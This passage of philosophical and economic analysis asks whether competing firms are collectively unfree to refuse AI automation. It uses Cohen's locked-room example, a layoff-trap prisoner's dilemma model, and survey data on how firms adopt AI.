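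Ehring argued that Cohen had not shown that individual workers are not forced to sell their labour power. He also held that being forced is a matter of degree in the disputed cases, so we should not expect a definite yes or no. But he thought individual workers have less freedom in selling their labour power, whatever we say about the class.

One of his examples contrasts leaving prison temporarily with leaving permanently. A prisoner can work hard, save her wages and go out for six months. If she does well outside and wins a lottery, she is released permanently, but the chance of this is only 5 per cent. Otherwise she returns to prison and must work and save for another year before she can try again.

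Ehring assigns a value of 10 to staying in prison, 50 to permanent release and 5 to failure. The expected value of trying is therefore 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 5 = 7.25, which is worse than staying, though we can suppose it is not particularly bad. But if each attempt has the same 5 per cent chance, the prisoner would need twenty attempts on average to get out for good, which would take about thirty years. So she is free to leave for six months at a time, but in an important sense she is forced to remain a prisoner. Ehring thinks the same may be true of a worker who can open a shop but has little chance of keeping it open.

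Expected values can also hide a risk of disaster. Ehring discusses a case, suggested by a referee, in which a person can stay where she is, with a value of 10, or take an alternative with an 80 per cent chance of a value of 5 and a 20 per cent chance of a value of 1. The alternative's expected value is 4.2, slightly above the level of 4 that counts as disaster, but the referee thought a one-in-five chance of disaster too risky. If so, we cannot tell whether an alternative is acceptable from its expected value alone.

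Cohen had discussed a similar objection about workers, who could end up worse off if they started a business and it failed. According to NYU's notes, he thought the answer depended on how much risk a person finds acceptable, and that this could help explain why immigrants more often tried to leave the working class. Those who faced prejudice or did not speak the language well already had poor prospects as workers, so a risk that seemed reckless to someone with a secure job might seem reasonable to them.

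### When the group consists of firms

Suppose the group is twenty competing insurers, and at most three of them could keep human adjusters in charge at the same time. The cave objection has little force here, because when an insurer loses customers to a rival's lower premiums, the cause is a decision by the rival's managers, even if they meant the insurer no harm.

Hindriks's objection applies to the industry but not to the firms in it. Each insurer can make decisions, so he could call each one free or unfree. The twenty insurers may be unable to make decisions as a group, but it could still be true that at most three of them can refuse to automate together.

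The more important objection is that only individuals' freedom counts. Schmidt argues that even if companies can be autonomous, freedom need not be valuable for them, since something can be an agent without being a person with moral standing. If he is right, the insurers' collective unfreedom is not bad in itself, and we would have to ask whether it harms the customer who cannot find anyone to hear her case or the adjuster who loses her job. The triviality objection is therefore stronger for firms than for workers. For example, nobody minds that twenty insurers could not all rent the office opposite the station.

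A firm's freedom can matter for blame even if it has no value of its own. When a company says it cannot pay its debts, its creditors want to know whether it really cannot or would rather not, even if they do not care about the company's freedom. Similarly, managers who say they could not keep their adjusters are offering an excuse, and we need to know whether it is true.

Some philosophers doubt that we can blame a corporation, because they think it has no free will and merely responds to outside forces. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations*, argues that corporations that qualify as moral agents have free will because they act from their own motives. *Do group agents have free will?* (2025) observes that philosophers have seldom discussed the question in depth, although people commonly hold corporations and states responsible. But we don't need to settle whether an insurer has free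 will to ask whether it would have succeeded in keeping its adjusters.

Brenkert's and Ehring's criticisms apply to firms almost unchanged. If seventeen insurers have automated and only two of the three places are taken, it doesn't follow that every insurer could take the last one. It might be open only to a firm whose customers will pay more to have a person judge their claims. An insurer with large reserves might keep its adjusters for two years at a loss and then have to let them go. If its managers said today that they could not refuse to automate, they would be wrong about the next two years but might be right about the next ten.

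## Whether competing firms are in the prisoners' position

Only three of the twenty insurers could keep human adjusters, so refusing automation was like leaving Cohen's locked room. Some industries may work like this, but in others all the firms could refuse together, and a firm would suffer only if it refused while its rivals automated. Managers in either kind of industry might say that competition leaves them no choice, but only the firms competing for limited places are collectively unfree in Cohen's sense.

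### Scarce places and joint restraint

A course of action has scarce places if only a few members of a group can take it before it closes to the rest. Suppose a town has eight travel agencies, but only enough customers who want to talk to a human agent to keep two of them in business. Any of the eight could keep its agents if at most one other did. The agencies are like prisoners with too few keys, and by Cohen's measure they score 2/8, or 0.25.

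A course of action calls for joint restraint if it harms a member who takes it alone but is bearable if everyone takes it. For example, eight shopkeepers on a street might all like to close on Sundays. If the baker closes alone, his Sunday customers will go to the bakery across the road, and some of them will keep shopping there. If all eight close, people will buy their bread on Saturday. Since all eight can close together, their ratio is 8/8 and they are not collectively unfree, although the baker may be right that he cannot close while the others stay open.

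Any one prisoner could leave, but they could not all leave. The shopkeepers are therefore in the reverse position, since they could all close together, though perhaps none could close alone. So a manager who shows that no firm could refuse automation by itself has not shown that firms could not refuse it together. Inferring the second from the first would be the fallacy of composition, applied to a lack of freedom.

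### Ten firms and an outsider

Both patterns can occur in a single market, as an invented example shows. Ten firms sell the same service, and each needs at least 7 per cent of the customers to stay in business. Thirty per cent of customers insist on a service run by people. The other 70 per cent buy from whoever is cheapest, which will be an automated firm if there is one. An automated firm can serve any number of these customers. Firms of the same kind divide their customers equally. Here, a firm "can refuse" if it can refuse to automate and survive.

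| Firms refusing, out of ten | Share of custom for each refuser | The same, if an outsider also competes and automates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 9 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |

Without the outsider, up to four firms can refuse to automate, because enough customers insist on people to sustain them. If a fifth refuses, each refuser's share of the market falls to 6 per cent. If nine refuse, each has little more than 3 per cent, and the one automated firm has 70 per cent. But if all ten refuse, no automated firm is left to undercut them, and each has 10 per cent.

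All ten firms can refuse, so on Cohen's definition they are not collectively unfree. But they face a difficulty that his prisoners did not. If two prisoners can leave a room, so can one, whereas here ten firms can refuse although seven cannot. If the firms gave up automation one at a time, the refusers would do well until the fifth joined them, and from then on all of them would be failing until the tenth joined. All ten could reach refusal only by switching at roughly the same time, or by having enough savings to survive the period when between five and nine firms were refusing.

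Another difference is that the fifth firm to refuse automation ruins the first four refusers as well as itself. A prisoner who reaches the door late finds it shut, but the one who has already left stays out.

Now suppose there is an outsider, perhaps a foreign company, that automates whatever the ten do. The 70 per cent can then always buy from a cheaper firm. If all ten firms refuse, they share the remaining 30 per cent, or 3 per cent each. At most four can refuse together, so the ratio falls to 0.4 and the ten are collectively unfree. Each of them also shares in the unfreedom on Cohen's stricter test, because whichever four refused, a fifth could not.

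If we count the outsider as a member of the group, however, all eleven firms can refuse, with about 9 per cent each. So in the same market, the ten are collectively unfree to refuse but the eleven are not. These claims are consistent because we hold the outsider's conduct fixed when we ask about the ten and let it vary when we ask about the eleven. Similarly, we say that the ten prisoners in Cohen's room cannot all leave because we assume the gaoler will not unlock the door. If we counted him in the group, and he could choose to unlock it, all ten could leave.

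The answer therefore depends on which firms we count as the group, and the right group depends on why we are asking. A regulator whose powers stop at the border has to ask about the ten firms, while diplomats drafting a treaty that the outsider's government might sign can ask about all eleven. If anyone can rent the software and quickly enter the market, bringing in the current outsider helps only until a twelfth firm appears. All the firms that could ever enter the market might still be able to refuse together, but nobody could list them, let alone get them all to agree.

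A single automated outsider is enough to break the restraint only because we assumed that it could serve every customer who wanted it. If it could serve no more than 20 per cent of the market, the ten firms would have 8 per cent each, which is enough to stay in business. They would fail only if it could serve more than 30 per cent. This is one reason why a rival selling software threatens such a pact more than a rival that has to hire and train people before it can grow.

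The number of firms that can refuse to automate depends on how many customers insist on being served by people. For every further 7 per cent of the market that insists, one more firm can refuse. If 70 per cent insisted, all ten could refuse no matter what the outsider did.

### A lead that only one firm can hold

In a race to develop a technology, a firm that is well ahead can have people check work that its rivals leave to AI, lose some months by doing so, and still have the best product. Each of five developers might be able to gain such a lead if it tried and the others did not try harder, but at most one can have it, so their ratio is 1/5.

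This shortage is logically unavoidable. A second key would let another prisoner out, and new customers would keep another human-run firm in business, but no law or change of taste could put two firms each ahead of the other. Five firms can therefore hardly complain that they cannot all lead. The shortage matters when firms make something else depend on leading, as the AI developer Anthropic did in 2026 when it tied its willingness to pause to having a significant lead.

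Suppose all five developers adopt the rule that they will pause only while they are at least six months ahead of everyone else. One of them is eight months ahead, so it pauses. The others carry on, and after two months its lead is down to six months and it has to resume work. The other four never pause, though they too have kept the rule and can truthfully say they are willing to pause.

If all five firms paused at once, their relative positions would not change. Only a limited number of firms can pause from a lead, but a firm without one could still join a collective pause. It would have to trust the others to stop too, and any sixth developer that had not agreed to pause could use the time to catch up.

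### The AI Layoff Trap

In the ten-firm market, a firm that refuses to automate suffers because its customers go to cheaper rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how one firm's automation can also hurt the others, because the workers it lays off have less money to spend on what all the firms sell. The paper uses a formal model to explain why firms that foresee this do not stop automating.

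There are *N* identical firms, each with *L* tasks that people do at first. Firm *i* chooses a share αᵢ of its tasks, from 0 to 1, to automate with AI. A task costs the wage *w* if a person does it and *c* if AI does it, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms also face an integration cost, scaled by *k*, that grows with the square of αᵢ because later tasks are harder to automate. Output is the same whoever does the work.

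Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and owners, for simplicity, spend nothing on them. A laid-off worker gets back a fraction η of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* in sales. Because all the firms produce the same amount and sell at the same price, each of them bears one *N*th of that loss, whichever firm caused it. Firm *i*'s profit is then:

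πᵢ = Π₀ + L × [ αᵢ(s − ℓ/N) − (k/2)αᵢ² − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of the other firms' α) ]

Π₀ is what each firm would earn if none automated. The first two terms in the bracket depend only on the firm's own choice and give what it saves by automating, less its own share of the lost sales and the integration cost. The last term is the harm from its rivals' layoffs, which the firm cannot influence. So whatever its rivals do, the firm's profit rises with each task it automates, as long as *s* is greater than ℓ/*N* plus the cost of integrating that task.

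A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the others do. A manager for whom automating is dominant does not have to guess what her rivals are planning. If they all promised to refuse, she would be richer, but she would still do better by automating.

Take ten firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.6, and no integration cost. Let workers spend 90 per cent of their income on the industry's products and recover 30 per cent of their wages after a layoff, so that each automated task destroys 0.63 of demand. Each firm bears 0.063 of this and saves 0.4. With no integration cost a firm will automate everything or nothing, and we can work out the profit per task for any number of automating firms, compared with a world in which nobody automates:

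| Firms that automate | Each automating firm | Each refusing firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.337 | −0.063 |
| 6 | +0.022 | −0.378 |
| 7 | −0.041 | −0.441 |
| 9 | −0.167 | −0.567 |
| 10 | −0.23 | – |

A firm that automates alone gains 0.337. If all ten automate, each loses 0.23 compared with all refusing. But a firm that refuses while the other nine automate loses 0.567, so it would rather automate too. Switching to automation gains a firm 0.337 in every row, so automating is dominant. Firms that automate end up ahead of where they started as long as no more than six do so. Once a seventh automates, all ten are behind. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone has a reason to make the choice that leaves them all worse off. The prisoners in that name are unrelated to Cohen's.

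With an integration cost, firms automate part of the work. Each one chooses the rate (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*, whereas the rate that would give the industry the highest total profit is (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The excess is the difference between them:

over-automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

The formula holds when both rates lie between 0 and 1. With a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, a demand loss of 0.35, *k* = 1 and ten firms, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, though 35 per cent would be best for all of them. The excess grows with the number of firms because each firm bears a smaller share of the demand loss it causes. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it does not over-automate.

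Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider whether some of the firms could agree to hold back. A coalition of *M* firms takes into account *M*/*N* of the lost demand, so it automates less than its members would separately, but more than all *N* firms would if they decided together. In the example without integration costs, if seven firms refused while three automated, the seven would each lose 0.189, less than the 0.23 they lose when everyone automates. A pact can therefore benefit its members even if some firms stay out, whereas in the earlier market a single automated outsider with enough capacity could defeat it. But the three outsiders would each come out 0.211 ahead, and any of the seven could gain 0.337 by breaking the pact.

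They give several reasons why a pact among all the firms would fail too. No firm has an incentive to keep it, the harm is spread thinly over many rivals, investments in automation are hard to reverse, and firms cannot observe how much of a rival's work AI is doing. The last claim is debatable. Their own introduction cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 while its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said publicly that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Rivals would almost certainly have known about this. But to enforce a contract, they would need to know which tasks the software had taken over, and they could not learn that from the number of layoffs.

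Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax authority could find out more, since it can demand payroll and procurement records. The tax they recommend charges each firm for the harm it does to the others. In the example, the tax is 0.567 per automated task, which would turn the lone automator's gain of 0.337 into a loss of 0.23. They add that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, to firms outside its reach, so they suggest coordination between governments or charges at the border.

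### What the model leaves out

The model has one industry, one period and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that it identifies a weakness in the structure of competition rather than an existing crisis, because far more workers would have to be displaced before mass layoffs coincided with falling profits. The result also depends on laid-off workers ending up poorer. If they moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1, automation would raise demand for every firm, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because past studies found that displaced workers suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

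Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede most to an objection about interest rates. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. In an economy without frictions, interest rates would fall until someone borrowed the extra savings and spent or invested them, so the lost demand would reappear elsewhere and there would be no case for a corrective tax. They accept this, but answer that demand is destroyed if interest rates are already close to zero or if laid-off workers cannot borrow against future earnings. Their model contains no interest rate, so they offer this as a supporting argument, not a proven result.

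The objection weakens the case for a tax more than it weakens the claim that the firms are trapped. If spending shifts from groceries to yachts, the economy as a whole may be no poorer, but the grocers have still lost their customers.

The size of the industry limits the dilemma more seriously. If there is no integration cost, the firms are all better off refusing only if the lost demand per task exceeds the saving. If AI costs 0.6 of the wage, workers would have to spend well over 40 per cent of their income on this one industry, which is far more than anyone spends on insurance, for example. In a narrow industry the saving is larger than the loss, so the firms would make more money if they all automated. Even Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative figures, a saving of 0.7 and a loss of 0.35, give a dilemma only if integration costs are high enough. The dilemma therefore fits something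 like the whole mass market better than a trade with ten competitors.

Cheaper AI tightens this limit. As *c* approaches zero, the saving approaches the whole wage, which is at least as large as the spending lost. Past a certain point, the firms would choose total automation even if they decided together. They could still all refuse, and each would earn what it earned before, but they would give up the extra profit from automating. The firms would then need a reason other than their own earnings to make a pact to keep people in charge.

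The model's variable α also counts jobs, which is different from measuring human control. A company could lay off most of its staff and leave the few who remained in control of its decisions, or it could keep everyone on the payroll to approve whatever the software recommended. The argument about lost wages applies to human control only where removing people from decisions also means cutting their jobs.

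Finally, the model does not settle whether a lone refuser would go out of business, which depends on Π₀. The firms could be in a prisoner's dilemma either way. If each firm earned 0.6 per task before AI arrived, the lone refuser would still earn 0.033. If each earned 0.4, it would lose 0.167 per task and presumably close, whereas it would have earned 0.17 by automating along with the others.

### When all could refuse but none will

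In the version where a lone refuser survives, each of the ten firms could refuse, and all ten could refuse together and be better off than they are. But if they are out for profit, none will, which can make it seem that in practice they cannot.

In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) argues against this kind of inference. He is defending theories of justice that ask more of people than they will ever do. He accepts that nobody is required to do what they cannot do, but points out that someone may be able to do something they will not do. He is not going to dance like a chicken in the middle of a lecture, for example, although he easily could. In another of his examples, Bill dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to deal with it properly. Bill is still able to do it, and his selfishness does not excuse him. The same is true of everyone else who is just as selfish,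 even if that includes the entire human race.

Ten managers who could each refuse, but who each say they cannot bring themselves to give up the profit, are in the same position as the people in Bill's line. The fact that there are ten of them does not show that they are collectively unfree.

Bill can deal with his rubbish whatever the people behind him do with theirs, but the baker who wants to close on Sundays has difficulty because the other shops are open. If the shopkeepers line up and each says that he cannot close because of the rest, the length of the line is relevant, since each one's excuse depends on the others. Estlund's argument works for things that each person can do alone, which excludes a good deal of joint restraint.

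Estlund has a different example of actions that depend on each other. A patient will die without an operation in which one doctor, Slice, cuts and another, Patch, stitches. Cutting without stitching would be worse than no surgery. Both doctors go off to play golf, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice was right not to cut, given that nobody was going to stitch, and Patch had nothing to stitch. Something wrong seems to have happened, yet neither doctor violated a duty. Estlund suggests that there can be a "plural requirement" that Slice cut and Patch stitch. This means that each must do his part if the other does, and that it ought to be the case that both do, but the requirement is not a duty of either doctor or of any third agent made up of the two.

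Whether or not that account of duty is right, the doctors could have operated and saved the patient, but they preferred to play golf. Similarly, ten firms that could all refuse to automate are not collectively unfree merely because each prefers to automate, even if each would be foolish to refuse alone.

But doctors can usually coordinate by telephone. Competing firms may have no way to be sure what the others will do, and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, uses an example that shows why that matters. Four men who run a removal company drop a piano on a child, and lifting it takes all four. The company ought to lift it. But if one of them, Kewa, knows that the other three are about to run away, he cannot have a duty to lift his share. On her account, his duty was always to lift his share if he believed the others would lift theirs, and perhaps also to try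 to persuade them to stay.

The company at least exists. If the men have fled and four strangers are passing on the stairs, the strangers would first have to form a group that could lift the piano, and none of them can do that alone. Whether a stranger ought to try seems to depend on whether he expects the others to try, which depends on what they expect of him. Lawford-Smith also holds that arbitrarily grouping people does not make them a collective. A collective needs some organisation, such as a way of making decisions, and one that does not exist cannot have duties. Lawford-Smith's later paper *What ‘We’?* (2015) calls it a mistake to attribute obligations to uncoordinated groups at all.

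Ten competitors with no association and no means of checking on one another are closer to the strangers than to the company. If Lawford-Smith is right, we cannot say that the industry had a duty to refuse, but we can still say that the ten were not collectively unfree to refuse, because collective unfreedom does not depend on whether they are organised. They may lack group freedom, the freedom to refuse as one agent.

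The fact that the ten could always get organised doesn't show that they have this too, because that argument proves too much. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) sets out a dilemma that critics have raised for the republican account of domination. Republicans want to say that citizens can control their officials because they might coordinate. But if the possibility of coordinating is enough for an ability, countless groups are able to frustrate anybody's choices, and everyone is dominated by all of them. Likewise, if ten insurers are able to refuse as a body just because they might agree to, they are equally able to refuse cover to everyone called Smith. It is more sensible to ask what stands in the way of an agreement, such as an inability to verify one another's conduct or punish anyone who cheated.

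The remark "we could not all have refused" can mean two things. It can mean that if all ten firms had refused, at least one would have been ruined. We can check this against the payoffs, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is false. It can also mean that the firms had no way to get all ten to refuse. This may well be true, but then the obstacle is a lack of trust or enforcement, which a government might be able to remedy. A single manager who says "I could not have stopped the others" is usually right, but that doesn't mean the manager was unable to refuse.

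### Which way the constraint runs

In Cohen's locked room, one person's leaving stops the others from leaving, so if Ben goes, Anna is shut in. Joint restraint works the other way round. A firm that refuses to automate makes refusing easier for its rivals, and a firm that automates makes it harder. Ten people holding down a tent in a gale would be a better comparison. Together they can hold it without much trouble. Anyone can let go and run indoors, but each person who does so leaves a heavier load for the others, until the last few cannot hold the tent however hard they try.

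Anna's concern about trapping the other nine is therefore a reason not to use her freedom, whereas a firm that cared about its rivals would have a reason to use its freedom to refuse. In the layoff example, a firm that refuses while the other nine automate gives up 0.337 per task and saves its rivals 0.063 each, or 0.567 in total. Together, the rivals gain more from its refusal than it loses, although they are unlikely to compensate it.

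Cohen's prisoners and competing firms also have complaints against different parties. The prisoners can demand their freedom from the gaoler, and none of them has yet done anything to the others. A firm that cannot refuse to automate because its rivals have automated has no gaoler. Its rivals closed off its choice, and they may have the same complaint about it.

In the ten-firm market, the refusers do to each other, up to a point, what Ben does to Anna. The customers who insist on people can support only four firms, so once four have refused to automate, there is no room for a fifth. But the limit is four only because the other customers have gone to automated firms. Without those firms there would have been room for all ten, whereas Cohen's prisoners would have had only one way out even if none of them had ever touched the key.

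## Whether any one firm is forced to automate

A manager may admit that her firm could have kept people in charge but say that competition forced it to automate because refusing would have cost too much. Whether she is right depends on how bad refusing would have been. Under Cohen's test, an alternative is unacceptable if it is particularly bad and also worse than what the person is doing now.

Cohen's example was a choice between two English seaside resorts, Brighton and Margate. Suppose a family can afford a week in either and prefers Brighton. A week in Margate would be worse but not a calamity, so the family is not forced to go to Brighton. The test also requires the alternative to be worse than the option taken. If smoke has filled both staircases of a hotel and they are equally dangerous, the guests are forced to use a staircase, but not the east one in particular.

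The test helps answer Chaim Tannenbaum's objection to Cohen's claim that individual workers are free to leave their class. Tannenbaum thought the ways out were too risky, since a new shop may well fail. But a worker is forced to remain one only if opening a shop is both less wise than keeping her job and a particularly bad gamble. Marxists will find it hard to claim both, because the more wretched they say employment is, the less likely the gamble is to be worse.

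Managers also choose between gambles. Suppose an insurer has a 30 per cent chance of failing within five years if it keeps its adjusters and a 25 per cent chance if it automates, since the new system may be expensive or make costly mistakes. The managers could truthfully say that refusing to automate might ruin the company, but automating might ruin it too, and the risk is only five percentage points lower. They would have a much better case for saying they were forced to automate if the chances were 80 per cent and 10 per cent.

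### Three insurers

Imagine an insurer that would earn £7 million a year by keeping its adjusters and £10 million by automating. Refusing to automate is worse for the firm, but a profitable company is in no distress, so by Cohen's test it is not forced to automate. Its managers are like the family that prefers Brighton. Even if investors sold their shares because profits were lower, the fall in the share price would not close a company that can pay its bills.

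Another insurer would stay solvent if it refused, but its shares would become so cheap that a rival would buy it. This case is harder to judge because the purchase affects people differently. The shareholders receive a price they were willing to accept, and the customers still have a policy. The managers may lose their jobs, and the adjusters almost certainly will if the buyer automates. Losing independence therefore does not seem very bad in itself, although it might be for a charity or a cooperative that exists to do something its buyer would stop doing. The purchase would also end the firm's refusal. If it happened within a year, the managers could say they were able to keep people in charge only that long.

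The last insurer would go bankrupt, which is surely bad enough that the firm is forced to automate if automating would save it. If it would fail anyway because its rivals can automate more cheaply, refusing is no worse than automating, so the firm is not forced. It might even do better to keep its adjusters, pay its claims and close in an orderly way.

### The coercive laws of competition

Marx thought that competition compelled capitalists to adopt new machinery. In *Capital* he imagined an article worth twelve pence, made up of six pence of materials and six pence of value added by labour. One manufacturer finds a way to double his workers' output. Labour now adds only three pence to each article he makes, so his articles are worth nine pence each, while his rivals' are still worth twelve. If he sells at ten pence, he undercuts them by twopence and gains an extra penny on each sale. His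 rivals must then adopt the method too, and once they have, his extra penny disappears. Marx attributed this to a "coercive law of competition", which he thought also compelled capitalists to keep expanding their capital merely to preserve it.

He cited manufacturers who said the same of themselves. In 1863, twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked Parliament to limit children's working hours. They said they deplored the children's long hours but could not end them by an agreement among themselves. Each firm wanted a law that would bind its rivals as well.

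Hillel Steiner, Jan Narveson and Gary Young raised the possibility that capitalists are forced to act as they do, just as workers are. A worker must sell her labour power to live, and a capitalist must hire workers and invest or he will stop being a capitalist. If competition forces both, it is hard to see why only the worker should have a complaint.

Cohen replied that we must distinguish the capitalist from the person who occupies that position. A pianist must practise every day to keep giving concerts, but she is not forced to practise, because she could stop giving concerts. Similarly, a man who must invest to remain a capitalist can stop being one. He could sell his factory and live on the proceeds, or take a job. But a worker who gives up being a worker may have nothing to live on.

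Cohen added that no structure stops all capitalists from giving up their position. They could not all sell their firms, since somebody would have to buy them, but they could all give their firms to their workers or to the state. So capitalists are not collectively unfree to leave their class in the way he thought workers were.

These replies are convincing about people with money, but they do not show that a factory owner could keep the old machinery and stay in business, which the potters denied. Cohen would answer that the potters could have left the trade.

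### The firm and the people behind it

Cohen's capitalist could give up his business and do something else, but an insurance company has no life outside its business. If refusing to automate would bankrupt the company and automating would save it, the company is forced to automate, even if all its shareholders and directors could leave.

But selling shares or resigning does not keep the adjusters in charge. When a shareholder sells, someone else owns the shares and the company goes on as before. A director who resigns does not have to sign the order, but her successor may. Being able to leave affects whether each person is forced to take part, but not whether the company can refuse. A majority owner has more power than a small shareholder or a director, since she can tell the managers to accept lower profits for as long as the money lasts.

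Managers of a company with many shareholders might say that the law requires them to automate. *Adopt or Be Undercut* (2026) argues something similar about listed companies and public bodies. It claims that directors have a duty to pursue economic efficiency, and that competitors who cut costs with AI change what counts as efficient, so adopting AI becomes part of that duty. Competition then gradually removes the firms that don't adopt it. The argument is a prediction supported by sketches of a few sectors, and it probably makes the duty too strict. Courts usually give directors considerable room to decide what is good for a company, and a board could reasonably think that customers will pay for human judgement. The duty is a more plausible excuse once refusing to automate threatens to make the company insolvent, but then the pressure to automate comes mostly from the threat of insolvency.

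Employees usually have fewer options than owners. An adjuster who objects to the new system can resign, but she may need the wages, and other insurers may have installed it too. Enterprise DNA's *Companies Will Fire Non-AI Adopters, Major Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey by the software company WRITER and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, in which 60 per cent of companies planned to lay off staff who would not or could not adopt AI. The figure is weak evidence of how many people will lose their jobs this way, because WRITER sells AI to businesses and executives may not carry out the plans they report. Still, it suggests that many employees could not refuse as safely as their directors could.

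Freelancers are in the position of both a firm and a worker. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh who find work through online platforms. They adopted generative AI to avoid being replaced by it, but their competitors and clients had the same tools. Tasks took less time, and the freelancers said prices then fell. The paper calls this an "adoption bind" and offers it as a proposition to test, since none of them said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. If their accounts are right, a freelancer is closer to Marx's worker than to his manufacturer, because she has no factory to sell and loses her income if she loses her place in the market.

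### How many firms use AI

If competition forced ordinary firms to automate, we would expect the firms that had not automated to be few and in trouble. Most firms in the United States have not reported using AI. In the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of employers, 21.8 per cent said in late July 2026 that they had used it in some part of the business during the previous two weeks. According to the copy of the series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the figure rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by 4 October 2026. The latest figure, for the fortnight to 1 November, is 25.0 per cent, but the Bureau had changed the question by then.

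Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order led the Bureau to ask firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Willison also shows that adoption varies with firm size. Across the last six surveys with the old wording, an average of 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine. Because larger firms are more likely to use AI, the share of firms using it understates how much of the economy is involved. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Census Bureau researchers found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32 per cent of employment.

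A firm can also use AI without handing decisions to it. An insurer that drafts letters with a chatbot counts as a user even if people decide every claim. In the Census study by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 66 per cent of the firms that used AI did so to help with people's tasks, and only 2 per cent of them reduced employment. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, by Etheridge and Morais, examines a survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms from early 2026. About one in ten had a system built for their own operations, and roughly one in five of these had cut staff because of AI, compared with 3 per cent of firms that used only general tools such as ChatGPT.

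These figures are for jobs, so they don't show how many firms have kept human control. They suggest, though, that most firms have not yet had to compete with rivals that run on AI. We should be careful about inferring from the survival of firms that don't use AI that refusing does a firm little harm, because many of them have not yet faced much pressure to automate.

Large companies are automating more, but there is little sign of a general rise in profits. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero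 and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80 per cent of firms had so far seen no effect on employment or productivity, though firms expected larger effects within three years. Some businesses could therefore still do without AI in 2026, though there may have been industries in which none could.

### What happens to firms that do not adopt

We would learn more from comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports such a comparison for small and medium-sized businesses in 2025:

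| Use of AI | Revenue grew | Revenue fell |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 68% | 8.7% |
| Occasional | 43% | 9.6% |
| Rare or never | 37% | 21% |

Firms that rarely or never used AI were more than twice as likely to lose revenue as frequent users. But PYMNTS points out that this does not show that AI was the cause. A business that is losing customers may not have the money or energy to try new software. Occasional users also lost revenue almost as rarely as frequent users. If refusing AI caused the losses, even occasional use would seem to prevent nearly all of the added risk. About four in five of the firms that rarely or never used AI did not lose revenue.

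The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for businesses, found that 75 per cent of small businesses using AI thought that limiting their access would hurt their bottom line, as Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports. This finding shows that they expected to earn less, but not how many thought they would close.

A big company that refuses to adopt AI may do better or worse than its rivals, depending on how far they have adopted it. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), non-technology companies that used little or no AI had profit margins 2 to 3 percentage points above those in the early stages of adoption, but 12.6 points below the most advanced. Again, as the paper acknowledges, the companies with the most to gain may have adopted AI more aggressively.

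Experiments can deal with that problem, but they usually measure what happens to the firm that gets the technology. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which AI raised an online retailer's sales. They did not measure how competitors would respond, or whether the gains would last once everyone had similar tools. To detect harm to other firms, *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes testing whether firms with little exposure to AI do worse when their rivals in the same industry and province are more exposed. So far its firms are simulated, so it does not show how large the harm is.

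Older research on robots did find harm to competitors. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers, 598 of which bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The buyers became more productive and hired more people, but they expanded at the expense of their competitors, and overall employment tended to fall. The study covers an earlier period and only factory robots, but it shows that a firm can lose business because its rivals have automated. Counting firms can also mislead, because only about 1 per cent of the manufacturers bought robots, but those firms had a fifth of manufacturing employment.

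None of this work measures what proportion of the firms that refused to automate closed because they refused, which is the figure we most need. Surveys are particularly bad at measuring this because firms that have closed do not respond.

A firm may also lose a lot of business and survive, if the customers who stay are willing to pay more. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a premium law firm and a cheaper challenger. Some clients restrict the use of AI on their work, and others are flexible. If the premium firm does not adopt AI, its most profitable price is above its cost per hour by

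1/λ̄

where λ̄ is how sensitive its clients are to price, averaged over the work they bring.

Suppose that a one-dollar rise in price costs the firm 1 per cent of its restricted work and 3 per cent of its flexible work. With 100 hours of each, λ̄ is 0.02, so the firm charges $50 an hour above cost and makes $10,000 before overheads. The challenger then adopts AI and takes most of the flexible work, leaving the premium firm with 90 restricted hours and 30 flexible ones. λ̄ falls to 0.015, and the premium firm now charges about $67 above cost. Its profit before overheads falls to $8,000, a drop of only 20 per cent, although it has lost 40 per cent of its work. It will earn less but survive if its overheads are $7,000, but if they are $9,000 it will have to cut them or close.

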